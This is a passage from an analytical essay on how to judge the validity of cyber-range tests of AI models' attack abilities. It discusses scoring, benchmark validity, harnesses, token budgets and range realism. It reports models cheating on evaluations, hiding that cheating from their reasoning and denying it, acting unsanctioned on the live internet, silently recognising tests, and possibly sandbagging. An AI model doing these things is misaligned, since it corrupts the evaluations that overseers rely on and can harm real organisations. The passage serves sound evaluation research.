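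Suppose the model tried every machine in turn in four of the six takeovers. This works on a network of 40 machines, but would be slow and conspicuous on one of 4,000. The score of six would still be correct, but it would support a weaker claim about the model's ability to attack real networks. An unusual method isn't necessarily a fault, since it might work just as well in a real company. The commands the model ran are better evidence of its method than its written reasoning, which may leave out what led to a choice.

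The structural aspect concerns how testers combine the steps into a score. Many would give each step one point, which assumes that all steps are equally important and that success at one can make up for failure at another. Messick criticised Kane's algebra example on this ground. A student's total could hide a complete lack of one skill that calculus requires, and Kane had not examined whether a total was the right kind of score.

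The Google experts' estimates show how much the weights can matter. A model that can manage every stage except reconnaissance and preparing the tools scores five out of seven, or 71%, with equal weights, but about 45% when each stage is weighted by its average share of the cost. Working alone, this model would never get past the first stage, but it might be very useful to a person who could do the two missing stages. Neither score shows this, so a developer learns more from the results for each stage than from any total. The cost weights also have a weakness, because they describe what is expensive for people, and different things may be hard for a model.

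Results generalize less well when testers have time for only a few realistic ranges, a conflict that Messick also describes in educational testing. The setting can also affect results in unexpected ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers test AI agents, cites an experiment in which changing the language model that played a simulated shop customer moved the agents' success rate by up to nine percentage points. Results from a range with simulated employees could be just as sensitive to the model that plays them.

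Results can also vary between scorers. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between scorers that corrected for chance. Many cyber tests avoid this variation by having a program check for a hidden string. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, counted a success whenever the string appeared in the model's command, the command's result or the model's output. A program applies the same rule every time, but the rule can be wrong, so it is still worth having people independently score a sample of the logs.

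### How AI benchmarks fare

Few AI benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles published up to 2024 to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

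Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even an argument that the tasks were realistic. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the articles, the benchmark's makers chose all their material because it was readily available, and in another 27.0% they chose some of it for that reason. Bean and colleagues give the example of maths questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with, so the results would not predict how a model handles awkward ones. A cyber test built from old competition puzzles may have the same defect, because the organisers designed the puzzles so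 that someone could solve them in the time allowed.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers published academic benchmarks, so developers' private cyber ranges could be better or worse.

Caban discusses tests of agents, which are closer to cyber ranges. He cites an earlier study that found faulty tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Running a do-nothing agent on a cyber range takes very little effort and would expose the same fault. Caban also cites a count of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, a clear case of underrepresentation.

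Caban proposes a formula for how these faults combine to reduce a test's validity. If a test loses 30% of its validity through poor tasks, 20% through poor simulation and 25% through poor scoring, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and even that may be generous, because nobody has a unit for validity and the multiplication assumes that the losses are independent. When he applied the formula to five benchmark set-ups, he could not quantify the scoring term for any of them. The formula usefully shows that several tolerable faults can add up to a bad test, but an evaluator should not report its output as a measurement.

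### When every test ranks the models alike

To establish the external aspect of validity, an evaluator needs evidence that tests of the same ability agree (convergent evidence) and that tests of different abilities agree less (discriminant evidence).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety properties such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and calculated how closely the models' rankings agreed within and between groups. They also checked, for pairs of benchmarks, whether a single hidden ability predicted the models' individual answers as well as two separate abilities did.

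Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, while capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as those with the same label. One well-known benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, produced more agreement than a shared concept. Similar model rankings from two sets of capture-the-flag tasks are therefore weak evidence of a common attack ability, because the two sets share a format as well as a subject.

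Desai and colleagues left out every task that took more than one exchange with the model, so the study includes no cyber ranges. If range scores behave like the capability benchmarks, they may largely reflect a model's general ability. Such scores could still predict harm, since generally better models may also be better attackers. But they would not help a developer who had removed security material from a model's training data and wanted to know whether its attack ability had fallen, because the scores would change little whether or not the removal had worked.

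The strong agreement may also arise because larger models tend to be better at everything, which would make even quite distinct abilities rise together. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate size from ability using data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. Desai and colleagues list this public collection as covering 4,576 models and 6 benchmarks.

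Kearns compares three statistical models. Psychologists' factor models explain scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. They leave out the size of the AI model, so the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists' scaling models include size but leave out measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's own "structured capabilities model", size influences abilities, which produce scores with some error. It fitted the data better than the factor models, after allowing for complexity, and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than the scaling model.

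The method is promising but still hard for cyber evaluators to use, because it requires results from many models on many tests, and an evaluator may have only a handful of each. Outsiders also rarely know the size of a commercial model. For now, an evaluator can run the available models on the range, other cyber tests and a programming test, then check whether the range results add any information to the programming results.

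### The objection that validity is about causes

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) consider Messick's notion of validity far too broad. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In an earlier paper, Borsboom and colleagues had complained that theorists kept widening the concept without saying clearly what it means for a test to be valid. They separated that question from the questions of how to investigate validity and when to use a score.

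The objection is especially strong for AI, because correlations are so easy to find. If larger models do better at everything, range scores will correlate with attack ability even if the range really measures how well a model handles long documents. Testers can look for the cause with clean experiments that psychologists usually can't run on people. They could train a copy of the model on more security material and check that its range score rises while its programming score stays about the same. They could also change details of the range that should make no difference, such as the invented company's name, and check that the score stays the same.

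The condition that the attribute exists is harder to meet. "Attack ability" may be one attribute or a label for separate skills, such as gathering information, exploiting flaws and staying unnoticed. Gemini's results of 40% and 6.25% could reflect separate skills, although the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. If "attack ability" is only a label, no test can be valid for it under the 2004 definition, though a test could be valid for one of the skills.

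*A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) avoids this problem by separating the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. Doubts about whether attack ability is a single thing are then doubts about the construct and need not count against the range. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, defends the broader concept of validity on practical grounds. People design tests for a purpose, so validity research should examine whether a test serves that purpose. A range could satisfy the causal definition and still be useless for a release decision, because a developer could know that ability causes the differences in score without knowing which score is dangerous.

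Messick also says more about causes than the objection suggests. He wants a model of the processes that produce a performance, evidence that test-takers use those processes, and experiments, such as checking that knowledge scores rise after teaching. The two sides disagree more about what to call validity than about what a careful tester should do. The causal definition is still useful because it requires an evaluator to establish what produced the takeovers, rather than fill in all six rows of the table with correlations alone.

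### Whether consequences belong to validity

The causal definition leaves out what happens when people act on a score. Messick gave these consequences more weight over time. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) treated whether a test is adequate as a scientific question and whether using it is appropriate as an ethical one. In *Meaning and Values in Test Validation*, Messick (1988) argued for one concept covering both, because the meaning of a score and the values attached to it both shape what people do. For example, much the same range score could be labeled "dangerous cyber capability" or "skill at network administration", but only the first label suggests restricting the model.

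Messick presented the combined concept as a four-cell table, with evidence and consequences as the rows and interpretation and use as the columns. Shepard is sympathetic to the broad view but calls the table a mistake because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together.

He counts harm against validity only if it results from a fault in the test. Suppose a developer restricts the model after the six takeovers, and a hospital's security staff lose a tool they would have used to find and repair flaws. If the model had the ability, the policy caused the loss and the score was sound. If the model succeeded only because of a hint in the range, the loss is due to construct-irrelevant easiness, and the evaluator should repair the range.

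This rule suits release decisions well, partly because the people involved have interests at stake. A company that lost sales through a restriction could call an accurate test invalid if all harm counted against validity. But if no harm counted, evaluators would have less reason to review the effects of their restrictions and releases, and would miss one of the few chances to discover a faulty range.

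Some consequences of using a test change what its scores mean. Once a range score determines whether a developer may sell a model, the developer has a reason to train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the range, so the score could fall while the ability stays the same. Messick would say that the old interpretation no longer holds under the new use, and Borsboom and colleagues would say that ability has stopped causing the differences in score. On either view, evaluators need to check the range again once release decisions depend on it, for instance by running the same models on a second range that no developer has seen.

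## Ruling out other causes of a high or low score

Many factors other than cyber capability that raise or lower a score leave traces in the test records, so an evaluator can look for them before interpreting the score.

| Cause | Effect on score | Sign in the records | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended solution | Too high | The answer appears without the attack that should have produced it | Read the logs of every pass, repair the task and run it again |
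| Prior exposure to answers | Too high | The model gives the answer before examining the target, though often there is no sign | Use tasks whose solutions nobody has published |
| Weak harness | Too low | The model loses track of its work or misuses its tools | Try several harnesses, with repeated runs of each |
| Small token budget | Too low | Attempts end at the limit while still making progress | Raise the limit and report the score at each budget |
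| Safeguards and refusals | Too low, if the claim is about capability | The model declines, or the provider's filter blocks it | Test with safeguards off and count refusals separately |

### Passes without the intended attack

On 21 July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models break the rules of its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Common cases were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

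All five models in AISI's study tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that the details of a model's training matter more.

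An evaluator can't correct a score by subtracting these percentages, because they include failed attempts to cheat, and a model that tries a forbidden shortcut may still go on to solve the task properly. The percentages are also lower bounds, because AISI detected cheating with a language model that reads the logs and can miss cases. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

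Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the logs, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its own.

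A model can also pass without breaking a rule or carrying out an attack if the test's designers left the answer where the model could read it. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked for such cases in 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag tasks. They reconstructed each attempt from its logs and checked whether an attack on the target came before the hidden string first appeared. Of the 1,056 strings recovered, 72.9% followed an attack. Human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning alone. There was no evidence of either for the remaining 16.2%. Most of these were exposed answers (151 cases), while 17 came from recall or outside lookup.

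Counting only the passes with a demonstrated attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed their order, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. This standard is strict because it also rejects answers that models worked out legitimately without demonstrating an attack. Applying it also requires judgement. Language models did most of the labelling, and security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "no demonstrated attack" labels.

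Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler check, which searched for keywords in the command that first produced the answer. It flagged 28.2% of the passes backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. The same command can be part of a legitimate analysis in one attempt and reveal the answer by luck in another, depending on what came before. Evaluators therefore have to read the whole sequence, at least for the passes that a claim relies on.

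### Answers the model may have seen before

Prior exposure to a challenge can be obvious. In one attempt that Milner and colleagues describe, the model could not download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the right answer anyway. But a model that remembers only the general approach to a published challenge may go through every step and leave a convincing log. To detect this kind of exposure, evaluators need tasks the model cannot have seen.

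*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered models in live security competitions, whose challenges had not yet been released. The models solved 6.3% of these, compared with 14.4% of the challenges in a widely used public collection. The live challenges may have been harder, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the models' earlier exposure to the public ones. The models are also old now. *CTFusion* found more direct evidence by giving one harness a web search tool. Its success rate on the public collection rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying the answer.

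*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) went further and used software flaws whose solutions had never been public. The researchers tested models in five software environments. Four contained flaws that they had investigated themselves, including some that they had reported privately and that remained unrepaired. The fifth was a protocol variant that they built for the study. Programs with fixed rules graded the results, with no language model involved.

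Attack scores were much lower in the five nonpublic environments than on publicly disclosed flaws. Three combinations of model and harness succeeded in 161, 167 and 201 attacks on 209 disclosed flaws, or 77% to 96%. In the nonpublic environments, average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60, where 1 is full credit. The comparison between attack and repair was also less uniform there, with attack scores higher in three environments and repair scores higher in two. On the disclosed flaws, two of the three combinations were better at attack than at repair.

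Heldt and colleagues warn that their data cannot show that prior exposure inflated the scores on disclosed flaws. They graded the disclosed flaws pass or fail but gave partial credit on the nonpublic ones. The two sets of tests also used different models and harnesses, and the tasks may have differed in difficulty. The researchers chose the nonpublic software because they had expertise in it, and a flaw with no public solution could still resemble something in the training data.

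A cleaner design would test models trained before and after the solutions were published on the same flaws, with the same harness and grading. Newer models tend to be better anyway, so the evaluator would also test both on flaws that had stayed private. If the newer model scored 10 points higher than the older one on the private flaws and 25 points higher on the published ones, the extra 15 points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of exposure to the solutions.

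### The harness around the model

In September 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen published *The Offensive Frontier*, a ranking of 18 models that shows how much the harness may matter. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. The firm's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for how far the model got through an intrusion into a test network. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and Grok-4.5 second with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 was 15th with 13.

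Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, and reports that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. A developer relying on the original table would have placed the two models far apart. But Booz Allen published no score for the run with the harness, and doesn't say how Mythos or the other 16 models would have done with the same help. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says the harness closed a 67-point gap, but that figure is the difference between the two original scores, not a measured gain. The article also notes that Booz Allen launched a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to present such attacks as cheap and imminent, so someone else needs to repeat this unpublished result.

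Other studies find smaller and less predictable effects, mostly on general computing tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses across seven models and finds that none is consistently best, because a harness that helps one model may hinder another. It cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

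These findings are compatible with Booz Allen's if most of the gain comes from having a harness that works at all. Switching between good harnesses would then matter less, though it could still change a ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, with values from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is complete agreement. It recommends using several harnesses when the claim is about the model itself.

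Evaluators also need to know how much the score varies between identical runs. If two identical runs of one harness differ by five points, a six-point gap between two harnesses is very weak evidence that one is better. For a claim about what a capable attacker could achieve, the best harness is the relevant one, but the evaluator needs to confirm its lead on fresh attempts, because the more harnesses someone tries, the more likely one is to score well by luck.

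### The token budget

A token budget that is too small is easier to recognise, because the log ends at the limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's self-contained cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

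The underlying paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, includes a simple way to check whether a budget was large enough. It compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth in the pass rate is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below one point as weak. Suppose a model passes 58% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 66% within 50 million. Its pass rate rose 8 points when the tokens doubled, and the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so growth is 8 ÷ 0.301, or about 27 points. The 66% is therefore a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, growth was still above one point at 50 million tokens for all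 ten models tested.

Testers can't keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. In earlier work, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. Testers can instead set the budget to match the attacker their claim is about. A technical non-expert with $1,000 can afford only so many tokens, and a score at that budget is correct for that attacker even if a larger budget would raise it. Testing a claim about a state requires a much larger budget.

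Generous test conditions can also inflate a score. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had completed the task. On a set of expert-level exam questions, they found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points with such feedback and 9.3 without it, but they did not measure the effect on cyber tasks. A real attacker often knows whether a break-in has worked but gets no confirmation that a stolen file is the valuable one.

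### Safeguards, refusals and recognition of the test

A refusal looks like a failure in the total score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts as failures in its raw results but also reports a separate refusal rate, which readers need to tell whether a model refused to attack or was unable to. It identifies refusals from typical phrases of apology or inability and from the provider's content filter records. Refusals also affect comparisons between models, because some models refuse more often than others. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), most models almost never refused the hardest challenges, while GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time.

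In the October 2026 update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when the firm lacked privileged access to the models. The index marks such models with an asterisk but ranks them with the others. Their rankings reflect what an ordinary customer could get them to do on that setup, and show little about what they could do without safeguards. Even what a customer could get them to do may soon change. In the firm's original tests, one OpenAI model refused a task that a related model tuned for cyber work carried out.

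Government testers ask developers to disable safeguards so that they can measure a model's capability. When NIST and AISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, they compared it with US commercial models whose system-level safeguards had been disabled. AISI says that in its own tests it runs models without these safeguards and with internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do, but it acknowledges that the public gets the models under different conditions.

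Removing one source of error can introduce others. Internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but it also lets the model look up answers and reach systems that nobody meant it to attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's report on a test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts. Their attacks on real organisations failed.

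A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability, and good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act after release. The logs may not show whether the model recognised the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

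### Forty passes, seven of them invalid

Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at a task and passes 40, a score of 80%. The evaluator reads the logs and finds that seven passes are invalid because the model reached the answer without the intended attack. The score falls to 66% (33/50) if these seven count as failures, or to 77% (33/43) if they are excluded.

The two figures rest on different assumptions about the seven attempts. Let q be the share of them that the model would have passed if the shortcut had not existed. Its success rate would then have been (33 + 7q)/50. Counting the seven as failures assumes that q is zero. Excluding them assumes that the model would have passed them as often as it passed the other 43. If it would have passed all seven, the original 80% was correct, even though it counted passes that used the shortcut.

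Counting attempts in which the model took a shortcut as failures is right when the claim is about how often the model completes the intended attack under the rules, because the range was working and the model could have attempted that attack but did something else. It is also better if the model turned to shortcuts when it was stuck, because excluding those attempts would remove the hardest cases and inflate its success rate.

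Excluding attempts is right when the fault lay in the test and was unrelated to how the model was doing. For example, somebody may have forgotten to reset the range after earlier attempts, so the model began seven later attempts with the network already under its control. Those seven contain no information about its ability. The evaluator should preferably reset the range and rerun them, which avoids having to guess q.

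The choice of how to score cheating can matter far more than 11 points. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had run on its standard harness. METR estimated that the model completes tasks of 11.3 hours half the time if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual method, and tasks of over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

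The ten failures must be checked in the same way. If three of them occurred because the range crashed, and the seven invalid passes were also caused by flaws in the test, removing all ten runs makes the score 33/40, or 82.5%. An evaluator who checks only the passes will push every corrected score down. Heldt and colleagues dropped 34 of 288 records from their nonpublic tests based on how each run ended, regardless of its score. In a follow-up experiment, they kept runs that had only run out of time, since a timeout is a result.

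When the logs don't settle why the seven attempts went wrong, the evaluator should use the figure that makes the claim harder to support. Suppose that a developer's threshold is a 70% success rate. The 66% figure would let the developer report that the model falls short, but it assumes that the model would have failed nearly all of the seven attempts without the shortcut. Three successes among them would bring the rate to 72%. The developer should therefore use 77% when claiming that the model falls short, and anyone claiming that it has passed the threshold should use 66%.

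## Setting the realism of a cyber range

Once an evaluator has dealt with invalid passes and failures, the score fairly records what the model did on one range. How well it predicts what the model would do to a company depends on how the range differs from that company's network. No range can copy a company completely, so its builders have to choose what to reproduce. Designers of flight simulators, surgical trainers and emergency exercises have long faced the same choice. They discuss it in terms of fidelity, which is how closely a simulation matches the real thing in a stated respect.

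### Three kinds of fidelity

In *Simulation Fidelity in Training System Design*, Hays and Singer (1989) measure fidelity along two dimensions. Physical fidelity is the match in appearance, sound and feel. Functional fidelity is the match in the information the trainee receives and in how the simulation responds to the trainee's actions. Other researchers add psychological fidelity, which is how closely the simulation reproduces the thinking and pressure of the real task. A plywood cockpit with working instruments has low physical fidelity and high functional fidelity. Its psychological fidelity may also be low, since a simulated crash has no consequences for the pilot.

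*Reconsidering Fidelity in Simulation-Based Training* (Hamstra, Brydges et al., 2014) argues that how well a simulator functionally matches the task matters more for learning than how lifelike it looks. It recommends that medical educators replace the term "fidelity" with two separate terms, "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment".

Trials of transfer, which test whether people can use a skill outside the setting where they learned it, mostly support them. *The Effect of Bench Model Fidelity on Endourological Skills* (Matsumoto, Hamstra and colleagues, 2002) compared medical students who practised removing a stone from the urinary tract on a commercial model costing thousands of dollars with others who used a $20 model made partly from a cup and drinking straws. The two groups then did about equally well. *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of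 Learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 comparisons of this kind. Nearly all found no significant advantage for the more lifelike simulator, and the average difference was 1% to 2%.

These studies measured how much people learned, so they apply only partly to tests, which have to reproduce the difficulty of the real task as well as its steps. A cup and two straws may teach a student to handle an instrument, but they would be a poor way to estimate how many of that student's patients will have complications.

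Appearance may also matter more for AI models than for people. People in an exercise know it is an exercise and agree to act as if it were real, whereas a model may behave differently if small details reveal that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

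### How exercise planners decide what to simulate

Planners of exercises for people start with the objective and add only the realism it requires. Three American guides set out broadly similar steps: the government's doctrine for emergency exercises, known as HSEEP (Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program), NIST's SP 800-84 (2006) on exercises for computer systems, and the *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (2014) from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. A hospital preparing for a cyberattack might follow them like this:

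1. The planners write an objective that an observer can check, such as restoring patient records within four hours of losing them.
2. They choose a scenario that requires staff to do this, such as an extortion gang locking the records.
3. They schedule events. At 9:10 a ward reports blank screens, and at 10:00 a journalist telephones.
4. Control staff release each event on time, play the people who are absent, and stop the exercise if it endangers real patients.
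5. A pilot run shows whether the events make sense and the equipment works.
6. Afterwards, participants and observers compare what happened with the objective, and managers assign someone to fix each problem.

This exercise needs real backups because the objective is to restore them, but a written note can represent the attack. If the objective were to notice an intruder, the hospital would need realistic security logs and would not need the journalist.

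The most elaborate exercises include live attacks. Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre holds in Tallinn every year, brings together thousands of military defenders. The security training company SANS Institute has contributed a live industrial control system since 2025, according to its *SEC536*, so that participants face the consequences of a successful attack. The organisers supply the attackers, who try to put similar pressure on every team so that the defenders' scores are comparable. An AI model under test is instead the attacker, so the defence has to stay the same from run to run.

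A range built for training can be a poor choice for testing a model. Control staff may give a stuck team a hint so that its day is not wasted, but a hint in a test would inflate the score. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the institute looked for existing ranges and found none quite right. Many training ranges restrict the participant's options to demonstrate one weakness, and contain little that would confuse an attacker. Ghanem suspects that good representative ranges are rare because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

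Training ranges also tend to stay the same unless a participant changes something. In Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026), SANS instructor Simon Vernon says they often feel "static". On a static network, an attacker can return to a machine a day later and find it unchanged.

### Simulated users and background traffic

In a real company, hundreds of people log in, open files, mistype passwords and send each other documents. This activity hides an intruder's actions and leaves files and messages that the intruder can use. Employees can also fall for a deception, or become suspicious and call the security team. Range builders can imitate employees with scripts that perform actions on a schedule, or with language models that play the employees. Scripts can provide the background activity and some of the files, but reproducing the other files and messages, and employees'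 reactions to an attack, requires simulating judgement.

Irregular, a testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, bases the private scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench* on analyses of real incidents, then builds new networks for them. The scenarios include simulated employees whose caution varies with their role, though Irregular acknowledges that no simulation can perfectly reproduce the human factors of a working company.

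Poor background traffic can distort a test even when it looks plausible. In the late 1990s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated simulated network traffic containing attacks to test intrusion detection software. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared this traffic with traffic from a university server and found quirks of the simulation that could let a detector pick out attacks without recognising anything malicious about them. Mixing in real traffic made five detection methods catch fewer attacks. If the simulated users in a cyber range behaved too regularly, monitoring would likewise catch attacks too easily, and an attacking model's score would be too low.

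### Eight choices that affect a model's score

Building a cyber range to test AI models involves at least eight choices. Each has a common simplification, and most of these simplifications make the attack easier than it would be against a real company.

| Choice | Usual simplification | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The model begins inside the network | Too high for a claim about a whole attack |
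| Size | A few dozen machines | Too high if there is a planted flaw, perhaps too low if there is not |
| Route | The builders plant a route to the goal | Too high |
| Clutter | No old or irrelevant machines | Too high if clutter would only waste time, too low if old machines would be easy targets |
| Users | None | Too low for a model that deceives people well, too high if staff would have raised the alarm |
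| Monitoring | None, or automatic only | Too high |
| Penalty for being noticed | The attack continues regardless | Too high |
| Goal | One explicit goal that a program can check | Too high if real attackers must find out what is valuable, too low if they would settle for something else |

Builders have made these choices in different ways. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. Its successor, Zero Energy, simulates a better protected company that does commercial research. Two models had solved Zero Energy by December 2026. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an academic collection from Fudan University, combines flawed web applications with eight internal networks.

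**Starting access.** In early 2025, AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker had already got in. Ghanem explained that there are many ways to do that, and the institute wanted to know what a model would do next. This assumption is reasonable as long as any claim based on the results states it. In the Zero Energy range, the models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The range therefore tested less of the attack than its builders intended.

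How a network's size affects the difficulty of the test depends on whether the builders planted a flaw. A planted flaw is quicker to find in a smaller network, but if the builders planted none, a smaller network may contain fewer flaws. Suppose each machine independently has a 1% chance of having a flaw the model could use. A network of 40 machines then has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a network of 400 has a 98% chance.

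The security firm SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, sells other ranges with "known completion paths". Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* describes the scenarios as the firm's "greatest hits" from breaking into clients' networks with permission. These routes are realistic, but because they were selected from successful break-ins, they cannot show how often a typical company has one. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This removes the guarantee that an attack can succeed, but it also makes failure harder to interpret, because there may be no route to find.

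**Clutter.** In AgentCyberRange, 113 of the 156 internal machines are not part of the intended attack. The models wasted many steps on machines with no useful weakness, so removing them would probably have raised the models' scores. Zero Energy has no such extra machines, which saves the attacker time. But forgotten systems at a real company are often poorly maintained and can be easier to break into, so their absence may have made Zero Energy harder.

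Clutter should also contain information that connects one part of the network to another, such as Ghanem's example of a document on one machine that reveals how the rest of the network is organised. Software that assembles ranges automatically tends to lose such connections. Finding them can decide the outcome of a test. In one of the AgentCyberRange networks, models took over an internal wiki but did not search it properly for the information that led to the next machine.

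**Users.** Neither Zero Energy nor AgentCyberRange tests whether an AI can deceive employees. This omission matters most for claims about companies with good technical defences but trusting staff.

**Monitoring and penalty.** Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no security operations centre. Some of the AgentCyberRange networks have antivirus software, and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. The models repeatedly interacted with honeypots, which are decoy services meant to alert defenders.

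If detection has no consequences in a test, noisy behaviour doesn't show that a model is unable to be quiet, because the fastest approach is often noisy. The evaluator has to tell the model that detection ends the attempt, and enforce that rule. Otherwise, if someone later uses the alerts to estimate how often a security team would have stopped the model, the estimate will be too high.

**Goal.** In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues describe the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the model gets credit for each milestone it reaches. Zero Energy ends when the model gains administrative control of the research systems. AISI calls this goal narrow because an attacker would still have to use that control to cause harm. Ghanem wanted ranges to check for real effects, such as whether the data left the network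 or simulated industrial equipment behaved differently.

Making a range more realistic in one respect can also make it less realistic in another. AISI runs its ranges on virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers are lighter and would have been simpler, but Ghanem says they make it hard to include Windows or realistic network monitoring. AgentCyberRange uses containers and does not test attacks on Windows domains, the systems that many companies use to manage accounts. But AISI's virtual machines worked badly with a Windows security feature that relies on virtualisation, so the builders of Zero Energy switched the feature off. This made the range easier to attack than a company that uses it.

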